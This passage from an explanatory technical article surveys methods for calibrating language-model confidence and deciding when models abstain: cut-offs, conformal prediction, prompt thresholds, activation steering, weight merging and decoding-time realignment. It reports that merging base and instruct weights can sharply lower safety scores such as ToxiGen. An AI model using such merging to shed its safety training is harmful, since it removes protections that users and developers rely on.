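| Rule | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One cut-off, after a temperature per group | 46.3% | 10.5% |
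| One cut-off per group, original confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Treating the groups separately accounted for nearly all of the improvement with either method. Corrected confidence is more convenient than separate cut-offs when a person reads it, or when costs change often, because the same number works with every threshold. Neither method reliably met the target of keeping the error rate within 10%. Across ten random splits of the data, corrected confidence never met it, and separate cut-offs met it four times.

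A cut-off is also specific to one model. Wu and colleagues fitted a separate one for each model they tested because models spread their scores differently. GPT-5.4 returned so few distinct values that they had to use the same cut-off for 90% and 95% precision. Fitting a cut-off requires labelled cases, and most of them are uninformative when the target is strict, because only those near the top of the scale affect where the cut-off falls.

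On the platform, an older system flags accounts and SIRF reviews them. SIRF escalates the cases it scores as most clearly risky, about a tenth of the total, and releases those it scores as most clearly harmless. The rest stay with the older system. Wu and colleagues never let the model decide borderline accounts on its own, because no model they tested could identify more than a fifth of them at 95% precision. They report that the harmless accounts released were equal to 20% of the older system's false alarms, but they don't publish absolute numbers.

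Some developers now build models for this division of labour. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that return a probability for every option and leave the decision to the software that called them. Training uses log loss on correct answers and the full probability distributions of other models. The 27-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.020 on a leaderboard with hidden test questions, where five competitors had between 0.041 and 0.080. This single figure again covers many kinds of task, so it could hide errors that cancel out. For knowledge questions, "I don't know" can be one of the options, and training sets how readily the model chooses it, but software that receives all the probabilities can still apply a stricter rule for when to answer.

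The right response to low confidence depends on its cause. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. Looking something up can help with missing knowledge, but an ambiguous question calls for abstaining or asking the user what they meant. A confidence of 60% could reflect either, so the software can't choose what to do next from that number alone.

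Deferral fails unnoticed when new questions lead the model to make new confident errors, because these pass the confidence cut-off and are never reviewed. Reviewers see only low-confidence answers, so their verdicts won't reveal the problem. Detecting it requires labeling a random sample of accepted answers. If the new questions are merely harder and the model's confidence falls accordingly, errors stay under control but reviewers get more cases.

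### Sets of answers instead of a confidence

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. In a common version, someone runs the model on labelled questions and records one minus the probability it assigned to each right answer. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these values. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every option to which the model assigns at least 15%, so probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% would give a set of two answers. A less reliable model gets a higher threshold and larger sets.

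The guarantee holds if the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order, and if the model produces its probabilities in the same way for both. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested what happens when the second condition fails. It varied the serving temperature, which divides a model's scores just as temperature scaling does, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

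The experiment covered eight small models and four datasets. The target was for the prediction set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The models always ran with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5, but the threshold came either from those same settings or from each of eleven other combinations of quantization and temperature. The table shows how often the set contained the right answer, averaged over the models.

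| Dataset | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

In the example with four options, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 70% and 20% to 91% and 7%. The second answer then falls below the 15% limit and drops out of the set, even though the question and the model's weights haven't changed. The effect varied between models, and some sets on DBpedia-14 contained the right answer more often than the target required.

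Mixing labelled examples from all the settings raised the figure for MMLU-Pro only to 68.6%, still below the target. Computing a threshold for every combination of settings and using the most cautious one restored the target almost everywhere, but made the sets larger. This method can reuse the same labelled questions, since their right answers don't depend on the settings.

A change in the questions is harder to repair because it requires new labels. The guarantee is also an average over the mix of labelled questions. If that mix is half product questions and half tax questions, sets that contain the right answer 99% of the time on products and 81% on tax meet a 90% target. The company in the first example would therefore still need separate thresholds for its two uses.

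## Instructions, steering and merged weights

Software around a model can apply an answering threshold without changing how the model behaves. Chatbot users don't control that software, so they have to ask the model to be more careful. Developers who have the weights can also change a model's confidence directly, without retraining it.

### Thresholds in the prompt

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. The researchers gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions. In the first round the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling. In a later round they told the models to rate their confidence silently, answer if it was above a threshold, and otherwise pick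 a fifth option that meant asking for help. They repeated every question at eleven thresholds from 0% to 100%.

Abstention rose with the threshold and fell with first-round confidence, and for GPT-4o the two effects were about equally strong. But the models did not simply compare one number with the other. The fitted rule for GPT-4o, in percentage points, is

threshold at which it abstains half the time = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

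If GPT-4o followed the instruction exactly, the formula would not need the 1.80 or the 97.6, and the model would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence equalled the threshold. Instead, at 80% confidence it reached that point at a threshold of about 46%, so it often abstained when it was supposed to answer. Below about 54% confidence, the formula gives a negative threshold, so the model would abstain more than half the time even if told to answer at any confidence.

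| Model | Points of threshold offset by one point of confidence | Threshold at which it abstains half the time, at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact compliance | 1.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% |

The fourth model, Qwen3-Next-80B, had a factor of 1.49. DeepSeek switched from answering to abstaining very gradually, although it looks almost ideal in the table. According to its fitted curve, it would abstain at 80% confidence 13% of the time with a threshold of 0% and only 65% of the time with a threshold of 100%. Stricter thresholds improved accuracy only slightly. Each ten-point increase in the threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by about 1.1 points.

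How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. They also left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose. Their conclusion that models use confidence to decide whether to answer therefore applies to models and prompts that already produce a reasonable number of abstentions.

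The models' stated confidence was worse than their token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it also helped to predict when they would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Correcting a model's token probabilities would therefore not be enough to make its own decisions follow a threshold.

### Steering a model's activations

Kumaran and colleagues also used activation steering to change Gemma's tendency to answer. This method adds a fixed vector to a network's internal activations while it runs. To get the vector, they averaged the activations over 25 questions where Gemma strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 questions where it favoured the answer only weakly. Adding this vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. The table shows the results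 on 500 new questions. The middle two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Strongest push towards doubt | Strongest push towards confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Right | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Steering greatly changed how often Gemma answered but had little effect on how reliable its answers were. Steering towards confidence added about 30 percentage points of right answers and 29 of wrong ones, so only about half of the extra answers were right. Steering towards doubt made Gemma withhold two thirds of its answers, but accuracy rose only from 55.1% when it had to answer every question to 59.2% on the questions it still answered.

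Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and present this as causal evidence that confidence drives abstention. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of the "abstain" option, and the model abstains whenever that option is the most probable, so the measured shift and abstention are partly linked by construction. They also built the steering vector from the gap between answering and abstaining, so it may control the model's readiness to answer more than any estimate of being right.

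### Penalties for wrong answers

The models in those experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and had to reply with a single number without reasoning first. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer instead of a confidence threshold. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 99% confidence, yet the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made hardly any difference.

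The researchers then asked each model to state its confidence and had software, rather than the model, decide whether to answer or abstain, using the threshold that the penalty implies. The table shows four of the ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled to make different penalties comparable, and a model that always abstains scores zero.

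| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score, model decides | Score, software decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The software improved every model's score, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful confidence signals but fail to act on them. However, all ten models still scored below zero, so a user would have done better with a model that never answered. The models' stated confidence was also far too high on these questions for an outside threshold to work well without recalibration.

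*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports much the same result for 11 frontier models on maths, medical and science questions, with penalties of 1 to 100. Abstentions were "vanishingly rare" at every penalty, and as the penalty rose, the models' expected score soon fell below the score they would have got by always abstaining.

According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Kalai and colleagues later found, however, that four frontier models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. The prompt gave partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. This may matter because another experiment Moon cites found models much more sensitive to a reward for abstaining than to the size of a penalty.

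### Naming the option to abstain

A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open model series, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Some prompts included an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
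|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 points at every threshold, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention in both rows. With the line, abstention was already too high to rise much, but it also stayed nearly flat in several larger models where it could have risen further. In Qwen3-14B, for example, it rose from 63% to 66%.

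Poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain why the models fail to follow the threshold. Moon showed them one of their own answers together with the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but barely adjusted its abstention when it had to judge its own answers without being given the probability.

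Training for this skill had mixed results. Methods that put preference weights in the prompt suggest that a model could learn to respond to a stated threshold in the same way. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to do this at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But both versions were fragile, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt made them answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%.

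When software applies the threshold, a stricter setting can never produce more answers. Moon asked the 12 versions whether their answers were true and recalibrated the probability of "True" on labelled questions from the same test. The recalibrated probability was then compared with the threshold. The models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method scored clearly better than the prompt with the "I abstain" line. But when the labels came from one trivia collection and the questions from another with more obscure topics, the models answered too often at 75% and scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

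### Making the model question itself first

Users of closed models can combine prompting with a threshold in their own software. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) splits answering a question into three calls. The model lists the pieces of information it needs, scores its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average score reaches a threshold. Şenol tested this on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA with eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet.

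| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no abstention | 100% | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| Self-questioning, threshold 0.5 | 94.5% | 83.6% | 10.9% |
| Self-questioning, threshold 0.9 | 87.6% | 78.6% | 8.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9, wrong answers fell by about a third, and they fell for all eleven models. The method also lost 8.3 points of right answers to avoid 4.2 points of wrong ones, so it helps only when an error loses at least twice as much as a right answer gains. The threshold is also a coarse control, because moving it from 0.5 to 0.8 changed the share of questions answered by less than one point. Şenol describes the threshold as an operating setting, not a calibrated probability.

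### Whose answer is it?

A simple change in the prompt can also affect the confidence a model reports. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes an experiment with six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 series. The researchers placed an answer to an MMLU question either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had given it, or in the user's part, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

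The models were more confident in the answers presented as their own, though one might have expected the opposite from models that tend to agree with users. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of "true", 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points when they asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3-30B and less than 2 in Llama 3.1 70B.

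The remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. It takes one more call to the model, but no training, labels or access to the weights.

These gains may overstate the benefit in ordinary use. The researchers asked about all four options of every question, so three quarters of the "own" answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have reduced ECE. The answers that the models chose were right 58% to 83% of the time, so a large drop in confidence could make some models underconfident on those. The remedy also left much of the error uncorrected. For stated percentages, ECE averaged about 0.61 in the normal chat format, and the average improvement was 0.18.

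### Merging the base and instruct models

Hu and colleagues, who found that instruct models were far more overconfident than their base versions, tried to recover calibration by blending the two. In the simplest form of merging, each new weight is

new weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × instruct weight

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the instruct model. Most of the experiments use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the two methods give almost identical results. Merging requires no training and no graphics processor.

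For Llama-3.1-8B on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, a merge with λ = 0.7 had an ECE of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the instruct model. Accuracy rose from 29.1% to 33.0%. This merge was the most accurate of nine, so luck may account for some of the gain, but all nine were more accurate than the instruct model and had an ECE of 0.08 or less.

However, the same merge's score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format and length, fell from 73.0% to 28.8%. The next table shows how the balance differs between two models.

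| Model | λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 (base) | 32.7% | 0.059 | 7.8% |
| | 0.5 | 36.5% | 0.049 | 23.7% |
| | 0.9 | 37.7% | 0.064 | 39.2% |
| | 1 (instruct) | 37.7% | 0.191 | 73.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.037 | 20.3% |
| | 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.219 | 51.9% |
| | 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.341 | 77.6% |
| | 1 (instruct) | 47.8% | 0.478 | 80.6% |

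Llama became well calibrated when only a tenth of the base weights was mixed in, but it lost almost half of its IFEval score. Gemma kept nearly all of its instruction-following at λ = 0.9 and became more accurate, but was still badly overconfident. Hu and colleagues suggest λ = 0.5 as a default that needs no labelled questions. That default would leave Gemma with an ECE of 0.219, so a developer who wants calibrated confidence would still need temperature scaling or a similar method.

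Merging can also undo safety training. Hu and colleagues measured this for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with ToxiGen, a test of toxic output on which higher scores are safer. With 10% base weights, Gemma's score fell from 86.4 to 58.2 and Qwen's from 82.8 to 58.1. All nine Qwen merges scored slightly below the base model's 60.3, although the paper argues that a merge can't be less safe than the base model, which is already public. For a company whose customers currently use the instruct version, the drop from that version's score matters more than the comparison with the base model.

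Results on SimBench, which tests how well models predict the spread of people's answers to surveys and experiments, also suggest that merging reverses some of the sharpening from post-training. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for its instruct parent and 7.7 for its base parent.

### Weakening preferences while the model writes

It is hard to predict what averaging weights will do to a model's answers, but averaging the outputs of two models has a known effect. Decoding-time realignment runs the reference model and the preference-trained model side by side, and combines their probabilities for each next token:

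combined probability = π_ref^(1−λ) × π^λ ÷ a constant

If preference training has reached its optimum, π is proportional to π_ref × exp(r ÷ β). Substituting this into the formula gives

combined probability = π_ref × exp(λr ÷ β) ÷ a constant

This is the optimum for a penalty of β ÷ λ. A user can therefore imitate training with a larger β without retraining the model. With λ = 0.1, a model trained at β = 0.1 behaves as if it had been trained at β = 1.

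In the example where a 60/40 preference raised a 70% belief to 99.3%, the combined model's confidence at λ = 0.1 is 77.8%. When the judges instead preferred the other answer by 60 to 40, training made the model switch to that answer with 96% confidence. At the same λ, the combined model gives the original answer with 60.9% confidence. Temperature scaling could lower the 96% but not restore the original answer.

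A company could then adjust the strength of preferences in software, using a low λ for medical questions and a high one for brainstorming with the same two sets of weights. This is another case in which training doesn't fix a single result for every use. But a low λ, like a larger β, also weakens preferences for polite or harmless answers. For longer answers, combining probabilities one token at a time only approximates the formula, because the reward applies to the whole answer.

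Realignment can't correct faults in the reference model. That model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, which can add confident errors. Finding the λ that gives calibrated answers requires labelled questions, and running two models roughly doubles the computation if they are the same size.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Another option is to keep the assistant's answers and use the base model only to correct their confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2025 method of this kind, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, which needs no labelled answers.

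Fitting the assistant's temperature on questions where it and the base model choose different answers could produce the wrong temperature. Suppose the two models choose the same answer to 600 of 1,000 questions, with an average confidence of 65% for the base model and 95% for the assistant. Their answers match, so their accuracy on these questions must too. If the base model is calibrated on these questions, the assistant's confidence should also average 65%, and a developer can find the temperature that achieves this. On the other 400 questions, the base model's confidence in its own answer is weak evidence of how often the assistant's different answer is right.

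A temperature fitted on the 600 questions could still leave the assistant overconfident on the other 400, where it may be less accurate. An answer is also more likely to be right when the models agree, so a base model that is calibrated on all 1,000 questions may be underconfident on the 600 where they agree, and the assistant would then be underconfident there too. The base model is also a poor guide when it reasons step by step, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that such reasoning made base models underconfident on maths.

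Some evidence suggests that a single temperature can reverse much of preference training's effect on calibration. Moon compared four model series before and after their preference stage on multiple-choice questions. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 points, while accuracy barely changed. After both versions were temperature-scaled, their ECE differed by no more than 0.015, and AUROC hardly changed. In these models, the preference stage mostly rescaled confidence and left the ranking of answers by confidence intact.

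### Choosing a method

The methods differ in who can use them and in whether they change the model's confidence or only its willingness to answer.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or penalty in the prompt | Prompt | Almost none | Willingness to answer | Wording can matter more than the number |
| Self-questioning | Prompt | Two more calls per question | Willingness to answer | Withholds more right answers than wrong ones |
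| Presenting the answer as the user's | Prompt | One more call per answer | Stated confidence | Effect varies widely between models |
| Activation steering | Internal activations | Very little after setup | Willingness to answer | Poor at choosing which answers to withhold |
| Merging | Both sets of weights | None after merging | Answers and confidence | Can undo safety training and instruction-following |
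| Decoding-time realignment | Both models' token probabilities | A second model for every answer | Answers and confidence | Weakens useful preferences too |
| Base model's confidence | Both models' token probabilities | A second model during fitting | Confidence | Unreliable where the models disagree |

For a closed model, the most dependable method is to ask for its confidence in a separate call that presents the answer as the user's, recalibrate that confidence on labelled questions from the intended use, and have software apply the threshold. Anyone with the weights and a few hundred labelled questions can start with temperature scaling, which does not change the model's most probable answer or its safety training. When there are no labels, the base model's confidence is a reasonable substitute. Merging makes sense mainly for developers who also want its gains in accuracy and have the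 resources to repeat their safety tests.
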